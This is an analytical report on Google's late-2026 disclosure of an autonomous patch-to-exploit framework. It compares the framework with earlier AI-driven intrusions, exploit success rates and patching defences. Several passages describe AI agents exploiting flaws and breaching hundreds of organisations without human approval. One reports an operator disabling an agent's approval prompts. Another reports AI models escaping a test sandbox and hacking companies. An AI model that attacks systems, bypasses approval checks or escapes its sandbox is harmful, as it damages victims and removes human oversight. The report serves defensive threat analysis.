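A sceptic could point out that exploit_agent is a single framework and may have been only a trial. Google has not given a number of break-ins, and nobody outside the company has published an independent examination of the files. One such find can show that somebody has built and used an autonomous attack framework, but not how many others have done so or whether the approach is worthwhile for attackers.

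The press headlines are easier to criticise than Google's. *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a time that no other account gives for exploit_agent. The "minutes" may come from Vanderlee's general remark about agents, or from the PaperCut campaign. Riley reports that in one break-in during that campaign, the attackers gained control of an administrator account for the whole network within minutes, but only after they had got in. TechRadar's page title for Udinmwen's article also refers to "fully autonomous AI malware", although exploit_agent ran on the attacker's server and nobody has described it as malware that spreads to victims.

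Google's defenders could reply that its analysts have the files and that Mandiant has good reasons not to identify victims. They could also point to evidence from outside Google that attackers are using agents. On 13 November, three days before the report, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Markovic. The FBI doesn't sell security products, but its alert concerns a different tool, so it supports Google's claim about the general trend but not its claim that exploit_agent needed no human.

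The lack of a published critique is only weak evidence that Google is right. By early December, less than three weeks had passed since the disclosure, and researchers without the files could do little more than list what Google had left out. Costello, the only outside expert Information Age quotes on the find, explained Google's findings without trying to test them.

### Google's commercial interest

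Google sells a defense against the threat it describes and promoted it alongside the disclosure. Free Press Journal reports Google's view that defending at human speed against machine-speed threats is not feasible, followed by the company's offer of Google AI Threat Defense. The page title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's companion post is "Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense", and the technical report has a link near the top for requesting a product demonstration. The title of the May announcement also paired a "first" by attackers with Google's "latest defenses".

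In September GTIG said that the activity it had seen did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking, as CyberInsider reports, and that one China-linked group had tried to build an agent but had not succeeded. A company that wanted only to frighten customers could have left both statements out. The November report also includes findings that weaken Google's sales pitch, such as the noisy traces that make the frameworks easier to detect and the AI-written exploits that don't work.

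Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant also published their October guidance on ARTEX and similar tools for free. This is a weaker reply, because security companies often give away advice to attract customers. That post, too, describes machine-speed intrusions as a "new paradigm".

Misdescribing the framework would also be risky for Google, since the AI companies whose models the framework used could check Google's account against their own records. There is more reason to be cautious about Google's conclusion that defenders need AI products because attacks are getting faster. That conclusion requires evidence that such products work better than, say, installing patches sooner.

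### Where the readings part

How big a step exploit_agent is depends partly on what GTIG had ruled out in September. If GTIG had ruled out every kind of fully autonomous attack pipeline, as Riley reports, exploit_agent is the first exception. CyberInsider reports the same statement more narrowly, saying that GTIG had seen no end-to-end pipelines for discovering and exploiting *zero-days*. exploit_agent attacked n-days, so if CyberInsider is right, GTIG has still not reported the kind of pipeline it meant, and the November find is a first of an easier kind. Vanderlee also claims only that exploit_agent is the first example GTIG "identified", so there may have been earlier attacks that others found or that nobody noticed.

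Reliability and speed matter more to Hultquist's reading than to Vanderlee's. Even if exploit_agent were slow and most of its exploits failed, it would still have run without a human in the loop, and one could call that a threshold. But it would be a poor example of attackers gaining speed and scale. A high failure rate would not make it useless, since an attacker who can try thousands of websites cheaply needs only a few successes. Google has published neither a success rate nor a timing for exploit_agent, so this disagreement can't be settled from the public record.

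Hultquist concludes that defenders must adopt their own agents or risk falling behind. His description of the attacks equally supports the more modest conclusion that, if attackers mostly target known, unfixed issues, fixing them sooner will stop many of the attacks. LeMagIT's *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (2026) describes the wave of attacks with tools like ARTEX as spreading inexorably, but adds that the situation is not hopeless. Someone who thinks Google's evidence is thin could also support faster patching, because it would protect websites from human attackers even if exploit_agent never broke into anything.

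## Whether it was the first attack run without a human

Google claims that attackers have for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop. Several press reports go further and say that AI ran a whole attack. Google's published material supports its own claim, if "first" means the first case Google knows of, but does not support the larger one.

### Google's claim and the press version

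Otto's article opens with the end-to-end claim, but the sentence it quotes from Google goes no further than exploitation. Google's analysts may have told Otto more than they wrote, but he quotes no such remark.

Riley makes a narrower claim than Google. He writes that attackers used AI with no human in the loop to turn security patches into exploits. His claim is easier to defend because "discovery" overstates what exploit_agent did. The vendor had already found and fixed each flaw, and the framework only had to work out what had been fixed.

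Google's claim of a "first" also covers only cases that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has identified. Vanderlee used the word "identified" about exploit_agent, and GTIG had used it in May about the AI-developed zero-day. Cases published by others therefore matter in judging whether exploit_agent was first.

### What Google had seen by September

GTIG's 8 September edition is the baseline for the claim. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that GTIG had by then seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that GTIG had seen none for zero-days. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the research described a gradual shift towards agents rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

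The credential theft in that edition that took under six hours helps show what GTIG meant by "fully autonomous". A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a framework around an AI coding chatbot. The framework's agents compromised thousands of credentials. Riley adds that the traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate.

GTIG still did not count this as fully autonomous, probably because the credential thief had already got in before the agents began work, whereas exploit_agent was supposed to break in itself. The reason can't be that a person built and started the framework, since somebody also built and started exploit_agent.

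The change may have taken longer than the ten weeks between the two editions. Riley writes that the September edition covered activity from the second quarter, April to June. The November edition includes events from late August and October. What GTIG saw in the second quarter therefore doesn't rule out that an attacker ran something like exploit_agent in July.

In their 30 October report on ARTEX, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant wrote of "highly-automated intrusions". The November edition, which shares two authors with that report, used the stronger phrase "fully automate", and the change was probably deliberate.

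### Earlier cases

#### The Claude espionage campaign

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar claim in November 2025, a year before Google. It reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic believed this was the first documented "large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention".

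People chose the targets. Claude then looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and deciding which data to take. A small number of the break-in attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

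The campaign Anthropic reported went further inside victims' systems than anything Google has published about exploit_agent. But a person approved the start of exploitation in that campaign, while exploit_agent started exploitation on its own. Anthropic's word "substantial" allows for such approvals, so both companies' claims to a "first" can be true.

#### The zero-day of May 2026

In the May case, well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack together. Google Threat Intelligence Group believed they had used an AI model "to support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. The word "support" is compatible with people having done much of the work.

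Finding that flaw was harder in one respect than what exploit_agent did, because there was no patch to show where it was. But the criminals may never have used the exploit, so we can learn little from the case about attacks that run by themselves.

#### The coding agents that CloudSEK found

A case from July 2026 is the most serious rival to exploit_agent as the first attack run without a human. Panwar, writing for the security company CloudSEK, describes an exposed server that held the working files of a Chinese-speaking criminal. (He is not the Russian-speaking access broker whom CloudSEK has also described.) The operator gave tasks to several AI coding agents through the messaging app Telegram and had switched off their usual requests for approval. When some requests still came through, he told an agent to "stop making me approve everything".

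The files covered 10 to 28 July. They contained 12,048 records of compromised sites running WordPress, a widely used program for publishing websites. The records came from 8,996 different websites, and each included an administrator account that the attacker had created. The operator also targeted cryptocurrency companies, and the files held working keys and customer data from some of them. Panwar writes that the agents ran "the full intrusion lifecycle unattended".

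If that is accurate, the operation fits the press version of "first" better than exploit_agent does, because it includes what happened after the break-ins. CloudSEK also had far more evidence than the press accounts give for exploit_agent, including the agents' session transcripts and the operator's command history.

The operator still named targets, handed out tasks and followed the results from his phone. Panwar writes that the operator found one large store of wallet keys "himself". Panwar doesn't always separate the agents' work from the operator's. For example, the WordPress break-ins came from an automated "pipeline", which could have been mostly ordinary scripts.

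Whether this operation or exploit_agent first automated discovery and exploitation depends partly on what counts as discovering a vulnerability. The operation's agents searched particular companies' systems for weaknesses, such as known flaws and exposed keys. Google's claim is about working out a mistake in a widely used program and then writing a new exploit for it, which Panwar does not report the agents doing. If searching for existing weaknesses counts as discovery, the operator CloudSEK described had arguably automated both steps by July. Google has not published when exploit_agent started running, so it is also uncertain which came first.

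#### Who did what

The table compares these cases with exploit_agent. "Not reported" means that the published accounts don't settle who did the step.

| Case | Chose the targets | Found the flaw | Wrote the exploit | Launched the attack | Acted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | People | Claude | Claude | Claude, after a person approved | Claude, with people deciding what to take |
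| AI-developed zero-day, May 2026 | People | People with an AI model | People with an AI model | Possibly nobody, since GTIG may have stopped it | No known activity |
| Credential theft in under six hours, second quarter of 2026 | Not reported | Agents scanned for flaws, after the attacker's own first break-in | Not reported | Agents, after the attacker started them | Agents collected credentials |
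| CloudSEK's coding agents, July 2026 | The operator, at least in the targeted campaign | Agents searched for weaknesses in targets' systems | Not reported | Agents, mostly without approval | Agents, scripts and the operator |
| exploit_agent, disclosed November 2026 | Not reported | The framework, starting from a patch | The framework | The framework | Not reported |

exploit_agent is the only case here in which the published account has software finding the flaw, writing the exploit and launching it without a person approving any of those steps. The end-to-end version would also need the last column, and probably the first. Claude had done much of the work in the last column by 2025, though under supervision.

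Attackers had also used AI in malware to do some of that later work. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that used a Gemini model to choose what to tap on a victim's phone. An attacker could in principle combine such abilities with a tool like exploit_agent, but the accounts of the November report don't describe anyone doing so.

### ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI

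The November report also covers attackers who used open-source penetration-testing frameworks, and some readers may have thought these attacks were also run without humans. The frameworks automate a lot. According to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a post by Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco, the frameworks can link reconnaissance, vulnerability testing and follow-on actions. Markovic writes that they can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on how the target responds.

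A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026. Once the operator sets a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the work into tasks for other agents, which need fairly little further human input. Cisco Talos reports that attackers, mostly criminals and groups linked to China, were using it within weeks.

PentAGI has a web page where a person can follow what the agents are doing. Cisco Talos found more than 700 installations reachable over the internet. That number indicates how widely people have installed the tool, but it isn't a count of attackers because it includes any installations that legitimate testers left reachable.

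GTIG's cases involving CAIRN and PentAGI are more limited than exploit_agent. Riley reports that one attacker used CAIRN, a multi-agent framework, during an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. He cites it as an example of attackers automating "discrete steps" but does not say which steps CAIRN carried out. Another attacker used a customised platform based on PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia from late August to early October. Scanning finds systems that may be vulnerable, and Riley does not report that the platform exploited any.

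Attackers were using similar tools before ARTEX existed. The May edition described a suspected Chinese group that deployed two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) thought this pointed towards discovery of flaws at scale with "minimal human oversight". That still means some human oversight, and GTIG did not call the activity a first.

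A Cisco Talos post is a bigger problem for Google's claim. On 13 November, three days before Google's report, Talos wrote that it had "seen full automation of the attack chain by these frameworks". Read literally, this would make exploit_agent at best one of several such systems. But in the same post, Talos expected autonomous lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) and autonomous data theft to come later. Talos's "attack chain" therefore seems to stop at around the same point as Google's description of exploit_agent.

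The remaining difference is that the frameworks Talos describes rely heavily on existing security tools, while exploit_agent wrote an exploit for each flaw it inferred. Talos gives no dated case of a framework writing exploits this way without a human. Its statement is a good reason to doubt that exploit_agent was the only framework to launch attacks by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that GTIG had found something new.

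### Automated attacks before LLMs

Attacks have run without a human for decades, which is an obvious objection to calling any recent one the first. A worm is a program that breaks into a computer, copies itself there and uses that computer to attack others. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that spread to thousands of machines by using software flaws and guessing passwords. After that, nobody had to choose its next target or approve a break-in.

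The Slammer worm of January 2003 is an even closer comparison, since it exploited an n-day. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in its database software six months earlier, but many operators had not installed it. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Its launch and spread were at least as automatic as anything GTIG attributes to exploit_agent, and we know its exploit worked.

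People still had to find the flaw and write the exploit for these worms. A worm could use only the methods its author had given it, so it became less useful as operators fixed the flaws those methods relied on. exploit_agent was supposed to keep producing new exploits as vendors released new patches.

Researchers had also automated part of that by 2008, when David Brumley and colleagues published *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their software compared a program before and after an update and generated exploits for the flaws it fixed. It succeeded for five Microsoft programs. The researchers acknowledged that their techniques might not work in every case, and warned that anyone who received an update early could use it to attack people still waiting for theirs.

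So the central idea of exploit_agent was at least 18 years old when Google disclosed the framework. But Brumley's team ran the 2008 software in a laboratory and did not connect it to a system that attacked real organisations. They also counted an input that triggered the flaw as an exploit, and such an input doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of a server.

In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, that went further. Seven computer systems autonomously found flaws in one another's software, wrote exploits and patches, and used them while their human teams watched. None of the systems used an LLM. The organisers had written the software for the contest and ran it in a simplified environment, and all the teams under attack had agreed to take part.

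#### What LLMs add

LLMs make this kind of automation work on a wider range of software. Older tools are good at finding crashes and certain dangerous patterns in code. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the most capable LLMs can also infer what a developer intended and notice where the code contradicts it. This helps with logic errors like the one in the May case. GTIG says the models still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

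An LLM can also read a vendor's notice, work in several programming languages and respond to an unexpected error, whereas a worm mostly repeats its author's instructions, so an attacker using an LLM needs less specialist work for each new application. This doesn't make an LLM more reliable than the older methods. Slammer did its one task extremely well, while an LLM may write a convincing exploit that doesn't work.

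### Which version of "first" holds

AI models had already broken into real companies in the summer of 2026 without anyone intending it, so The Jerusalem Post's broad claim that exploit_agent was the "first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack" is wrong. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traces the incidents involving Google's models to defects in a testing environment, and reports that the same defects had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Otto himself mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

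These break-ins were in one sense more autonomous than exploit_agent, because no person wanted to attack those companies. It is also reasonable to define a cyberattack as requiring an attacker, which would exclude accidents during a test and mean that exploit_agent may have been the first among deliberate attacks. But that definition requires a person behind the attack, so "without a human" can only mean that no human was involved in particular steps.

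The end-to-end version of the claim might still be true. Google would need to show that exploit_agent chose its own victims, or at least that it went on to take the data on the server without a person's help. Even then, CloudSEK's July operation might have a better claim to be first, depending on how much its operator did between giving a task and receiving the results.

Google's version of the claim is correct in a fairly specific sense. exploit_agent is the first publicly reported case in which attackers used LLMs to infer a flaw in widely used software, write an exploit for it and launch it against real targets, with no person directing or approving those steps. This conclusion relies on Google's account of the files and applies whether or not the exploits worked.

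## How fast and how reliably AI turns patches into working attacks

How quickly exploit_agent produces exploits and how many of them work matter more to people who run websites than whether it was the first of its kind. Google has not disclosed either figure or the number of victims. The best substitutes are two episodes from August and October 2026 whose outcomes other companies tracked, statistics on exploited flaws, and some laboratory tests.

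A success rate can mean the share of patches an AI system turns into working exploits or the share of servers an exploit compromises. A system might fail on nineteen of twenty patches but produce one exploit that compromises nearly every unpatched server it reaches. Most published figures are for servers. Hardly anyone outside laboratories tracks the rate for patches, because failed attempts to write an exploit usually leave no victim to report them.

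### Why attackers may prefer n-days

In its September study, nearly seven weeks before it disclosed exploit_agent, GTIG wrote that attackers were possibly finding it "more accessible or efficient" to use AI on n-days than to discover zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Riley reports that in November GTIG gave a reason for this, which was that an n-day comes with a finite amount of material to analyse.

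A patch gives an attacker a limited amount of material to analyse, which matters particularly with LLMs because their users generally pay for the text the models read and write. The attacker can roughly predict what it will cost to have a model analyse one patch. In a search for zero-days, the model may report dozens of suspected flaws, many of them harmless or imaginary, and somebody has to check each one. If the model finds nothing, the attacker doesn't know whether to stop or keep paying.

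The argument is weaker for the best-known n-days. Researchers have often already published working exploits for these, and an attacker who can copy one doesn't need AI to write another. AI should help most with patched flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and there are many of these. GTIG had observed exploitation of only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Many of the others are probably in obscure programs or of little use to an attacker. Some may have escaped only because writing an exploit took too long, and automating that work would put them at risk.

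### The PaperCut flaws

The best-documented case of AI-assisted attacks on a newly patched flaw involves PaperCut's print management software. The dates below come from Riley, Greig's *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (2026), and *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) by GreyNoise, a security company that runs sensors designed to attract attackers.

- Late August: Attackers exploited two flaws as zero-days. A university's security team gave PaperCut information that helped it reproduce the problem and develop a fix.
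- 27 August: PaperCut released patches and an emergency advisory, and urged customers to take their servers off the public internet.
- Within a day of disclosure: Security researchers, including the company Huntress, used LLMs to generate working exploits.
- 31 August: An attacker used AI to develop exploits for the same flaws and began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations.
- 9 September: GreyNoise published its analysis of the campaign.

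The researchers' exploits show that experts with an LLM could turn a patch into a working attack within a day for these two flaws. They don't show how much time the LLM saved, since skilled researchers have sometimes been as quick without one.

#### How firmly GreyNoise links the campaign to LLMs

The evidence that the campaign used LLMs is strong. Riley writes only that it "is believed to have relied on LLMs" to build its exploits, but GreyNoise states that the attacker used AI "to develop, test, and use exploits". GreyNoise hedges only about the attacker's language, which it considers likely to be Russian. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GreyNoise also identified the agent software and the model behind it. No account connects this attacker with the operator of exploit_agent.

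It is less clear how the attacker and the AI divided the work of writing the exploits. Markovic says the attacker built a working exploit and then handed the break-ins to agents, which did most of the work on their own. The accounts also don't establish whether the AI worked from the patch, PaperCut's advisory or something another researcher had published. The case is good evidence that AI can speed up attacks on n-days, but it doesn't show how well AI can work out an exploit by comparing patched and unpatched code.

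#### Speed

GreyNoise found that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a victim's server in under four hours, including the time taken to build a private test environment. Two hours later, the attacker had domain administrator rights, which give control over the accounts and machines on an organisation's network.

The four days before the attacker started are at least as important as those four hours. PaperCut published on a Thursday evening and the attacker began the following Monday, so many customers had one working day to install the patch. A framework that compares patches continuously, as Google says exploit_agent did, doesn't have to wait for a person to start the work. If it could also write an exploit in four hours, the exploit would have been ready before those customers had any working day to install the patch.

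Once the agents were running, GreyNoise recorded 11 compromised organisations in 26 seconds. This speed is weak evidence about AI, because an ordinary script can also send one finished exploit to many servers quickly.

#### Results

GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. How far the attacker got varied a lot:

| Result | Organisations | Share of the 395 |
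|---|---|---|
| Attacker collected login credentials | 280 | 71% |
| Attacker extracted operating system or domain secrets | 147 | 37% |
| Attacker gained domain administrator rights | 12 | 3% |

The agents were evidently much better at getting into a PaperCut server than at taking over the network around it. The successful takeovers lasted between 5 and 144 minutes. These shares cover only organisations that the attacker had already broken into. Calculating the exploit's reliability would also require the number of unpatched servers the agents attacked without success, which Markovic does not give.

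The agents were also unreliable at avoiding countries the attacker had ruled out. The attacker had listed 28, most of them in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in several, including Russia and Kazakhstan. An attacker may avoid certain countries to stay clear of their police, so this kind of mistake could draw police attention.

### The PHP flaws

The two PHP flaws patched on 21 October, which researchers called PHP2Shell, are the usual counterexample. PHP runs on about 70 percent of websites (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*), so a reliable exploit could have done far more damage than the one for PaperCut.

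One of the flaws had surfaced in a 2024 audit. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, said work on a fix repeatedly stalled, partly because nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). In 2026 a team of researchers called Calif found a way with the help of AI, built working exploits and reported them to the foundation. A flaw that specialists had set aside as impractical to exploit had become dangerous in two years, although this took capable people as well as a model.

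After the patch, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were likely AI-generated.

#### What happened to the attacks

The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but by 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). The BSI is Germany's federal office for cybersecurity. A day later, dozens of experts said the same and argued that most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. GTIG's John Hultquist said his team had not confirmed any exploitation but that it might have begun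 "in a limited fashion".

On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had used PHP2Shell exploits against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. SC Media UK's title, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, is a fair summary of the outcome. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

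The low number of break-ins reflects the defenders' response as well as the quality of the exploits. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patch, and many operators presumably updated faster than usual because the flaws were in the headlines. Exploits that failed under these conditions might have worked against an ordinary, neglected website. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the November updates corrected an incomplete fix from October.

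#### Why public exploits are a poor sample

Someone who posts an exploit on a code-sharing site may want attention, while an attacker with a working exploit has good reason to keep it private. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in the second week that none of the public PHP exploits appeared to work, while the security firms Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had unreleased ones that did. He also cited research by the company Root Evidence suggesting that public exploit code is a poor guide to whether criminals have a working exploit.

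Many of these postings are not serious attempts. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. He writes that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, but VulnCheck most often rejected entries on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contained no exploit code. So a 90% failure rate among public exploits for a flaw would not show that an AI system making a determined attempt would fail 90% of the time.

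Not all of the PHP attempts started from the patch, either. Calif had its exploits before the patch existed. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several companies saw attempts before the release, and Amazon traced some back to 17 October.

The difference between PaperCut and PHP probably has more to do with the flaws than with the AI. Sanabria called the PHP flaws "*really* tricky to exploit", whereas several groups had working PaperCut exploits within days. PaperCut is the closer comparison for exploit_agent because its software is a web application, the kind of program exploit_agent analysed, while PHP is the language many such applications are written in. However, a single flaw or pair of flaws is a very small sample.

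### What GTIG's counts measure

GTIG's September study covers January 2025 to August 2026. The number of newly disclosed flaws roughly doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages in the first two rows of this table. The last row is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that GTIG includes zero-days in its total of exploited flaws.

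| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Remainder, which should be n-days | 2.5 | 7 |

On these figures, n-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws a month, which narrowly fits GTIG's suggestion that most of the growth came from n-days. IT Pro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* gives GTIG's zero-day total for 2025. Using yearly totals instead of the rounded averages, zero-days and n-days contribute about equally to the growth. Overall growth is roughly 70 percent, lower than the "almost 100%" in the subheading of Woollacott's article.

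The number of exploited flaws that GTIG rates as high-risk rose more steeply, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. According to Greig, GTIG attributed the year's increase to fast attacks using high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

The August figures complicate the argument that attackers are turning from zero-days to n-days. Otto reports that GTIG counted 22 exploited zero-days that month, twice the 11 a month he gives for "earlier in 2026". Woollacott gives 11 as the average for January to August, which would mean that the other seven months averaged about nine and August was even more unusual. A single month can be high by chance, and the two PaperCut flaws should be among the 22. Anyone making that argument still has to explain why exploited zero-days doubled just before Google found exploit_agent.

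#### Why zero-day counts do not measure attacks on patched flaws

exploit_agent starts work when a patch appears, too late for its attacks to count as zero-day exploitation. It could break into a thousand websites and GTIG's zero-day count would not change.

The count also treats a flaw with three victims the same as one with three thousand. For example, the two PaperCut flaws qualify as zero-days because attackers used them before 27 August, but the 395 victims GreyNoise reported were attacked later, when a patch existed. A reader who saw only the zero-day figures would wrongly assume that those attacks came before the patch.

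Even a count of exploited n-days would be a poor measure of a tool like exploit_agent, because its attacks on a flaw that others have already exploited would add nothing to the total. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group also acknowledges that its zero-day numbers cover only the exploitation it tracks and may change as researchers discover older incidents.

### Whether attackers are getting faster

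GTIG's own example of fast exploitation is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Hacktron, an AI research agent working on the defenders' side, discovered the flaw. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure in early 2026, and five more groups did within seven days. Neither Greig nor Markovic reports that the attackers used AI, so the case mainly shows how little time defenders can have even if they didn't.

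For exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck statistics reported in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026). But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* describes early exploitation as "holding steady rather than accelerating", with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication.

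The median can fall while the number stays steady if attackers start exploiting fewer flaws that are months or years old, even if they get no faster with new ones. The steady number is the better test of the claim that AI turns fresh patches into attacks, and for the first half of 2026 it gives that claim little support. The number of disclosed flaws was growing quickly, so if AI had made new flaws much easier to exploit, one would expect more than 200.

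But VulnCheck's data stop at the end of June, before the PaperCut campaign and before the quarter in which GTIG places exploit_agent. Its list is also much longer than GTIG's, with 495 exploited flaws in six months. VulnCheck links much of the rise since 2024 to flaws in WordPress add-ons. Those flaws matter to anyone worried about attacks on web applications, and a shorter list could easily omit them.

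VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", The Next Web reports. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws he traced to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general. His conclusion concerns finding new flaws, so it is compatible with GTIG's view that attackers gain more from using AI on flaws that others have found.

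### Success rates in laboratory tests

Laboratory studies can count failures, so they come closest to measuring how often AI turns a known flaw into an exploit. Three from 2025 used quite different tests:

| Study | Sample | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CVE-Bench*, by Zhu and colleagues | 40 critical flaws in web applications | A successful attack on a test copy of the application | Up to 13% |
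| *CyberGym*, by Wang and colleagues | 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects | An input that triggered the flaw | 11.9% in the first published results |
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, by Ullah and colleagues | 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025 | An exploit that passed an automated check | 51%, at an average of $2.77 per flaw |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because triggering a flaw achieves less than a successful attack. Ullah and colleagues used a multi-agent framework that gathered published information about each flaw, so their test is the closest of the three to an attack on n-days. Zhu and colleagues tested the kind of software that exploit_agent targeted. None of the three tests includes finding a live website that still runs the old version or getting past its defences, so a success in the laboratory achieves less than a real break-in.

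However, the models in these studies were far behind those available when exploit_agent was running. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined one of the later models, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations in April, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that the model's ability to exploit flaws had indeed jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

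That difference supports GTIG's reasoning about n-days. Attackers can use a patch to do much of the work of finding the vulnerability. They still have to exploit it, and the evidence of AI progress is stronger for exploiting vulnerabilities than for finding them. Google hasn't said which models exploit_agent used, so we can't conclude that it was as capable as Mythos Preview.

exploit_agent may have been cheap enough to be useful to its operator even with a poor success rate. If each patch cost the $2.77 that Ullah and colleagues report, an attacker who succeeded with only one patch in twenty would spend about $55 on models for each working exploit. exploit_agent may have cost several times more to run, particularly with frontier models and large applications, but that could still have been small next to the wages of a person who can write exploits.

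## What defenders, vendors and AI companies can do

Operators who install each patch in time should be safe from exploit_agent's exploits. Many organisations don't patch that quickly, so Google, the US government and AI companies have also turned to other measures, including software that responds to break-ins automatically and limits on what AI models can do.

### Installing patches sooner

An organisation is exposed from the day attacks start until the day it installs the patch, and it avoids exposure if it installs the patch first. For example, if a vendor discloses a flaw and releases the patch on day 0, and attackers start exploiting the flaw on day 4, an organisation that installs the patch on day 14 is exposed for ten days, while one that installs it on day 3 isn't exposed.

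The table also shows what happens if attacks start on day 1, which a tool like exploit_agent might make possible, or if attackers use the flaw as a zero-day for five days before the patch.

| Patch installed on | Attacks start on day 4 | Attacks start on day 1 | Attacks start 5 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 0 days exposed | 2 days | 8 days |
| Day 14 | 10 days | 13 days | 19 days |
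| Day 43 | 39 days | 42 days | 48 days |

Faster attacks matter most to organisations that patch quickly. If attacks start on day 1 instead of day 4, an organisation that patches on day 3 goes from no exposure to two days of it. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch was already exposed for 39 days, so three more make little difference.

*Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) takes the 43-day median from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which put it at 32 days a year earlier. Organisations had also fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

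Estimates of how soon attacks usually start differ widely. Heaton cites an estimate from the security company Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure to exploitation is now under two days, whereas VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. The two companies are probably counting different flaws. Operators can't know in advance how soon a new flaw will be attacked, so they have reason to patch quickly even if most flaws never are.

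Fast patching doesn't prevent zero-day attacks, because they start before a patch exists. In the last column, even an operator who installed the patch the minute it was released would have been exposed for five days. Such an operator also has to look for signs of a break-in, because the patch doesn't remove an intruder.

#### Official deadlines

CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued new rules for federal agencies on 10 June in a directive called BOD 26-04. Agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly and may defer the others. The directive ranks flaws by four criteria:

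- whether the affected system is reachable from the internet
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them

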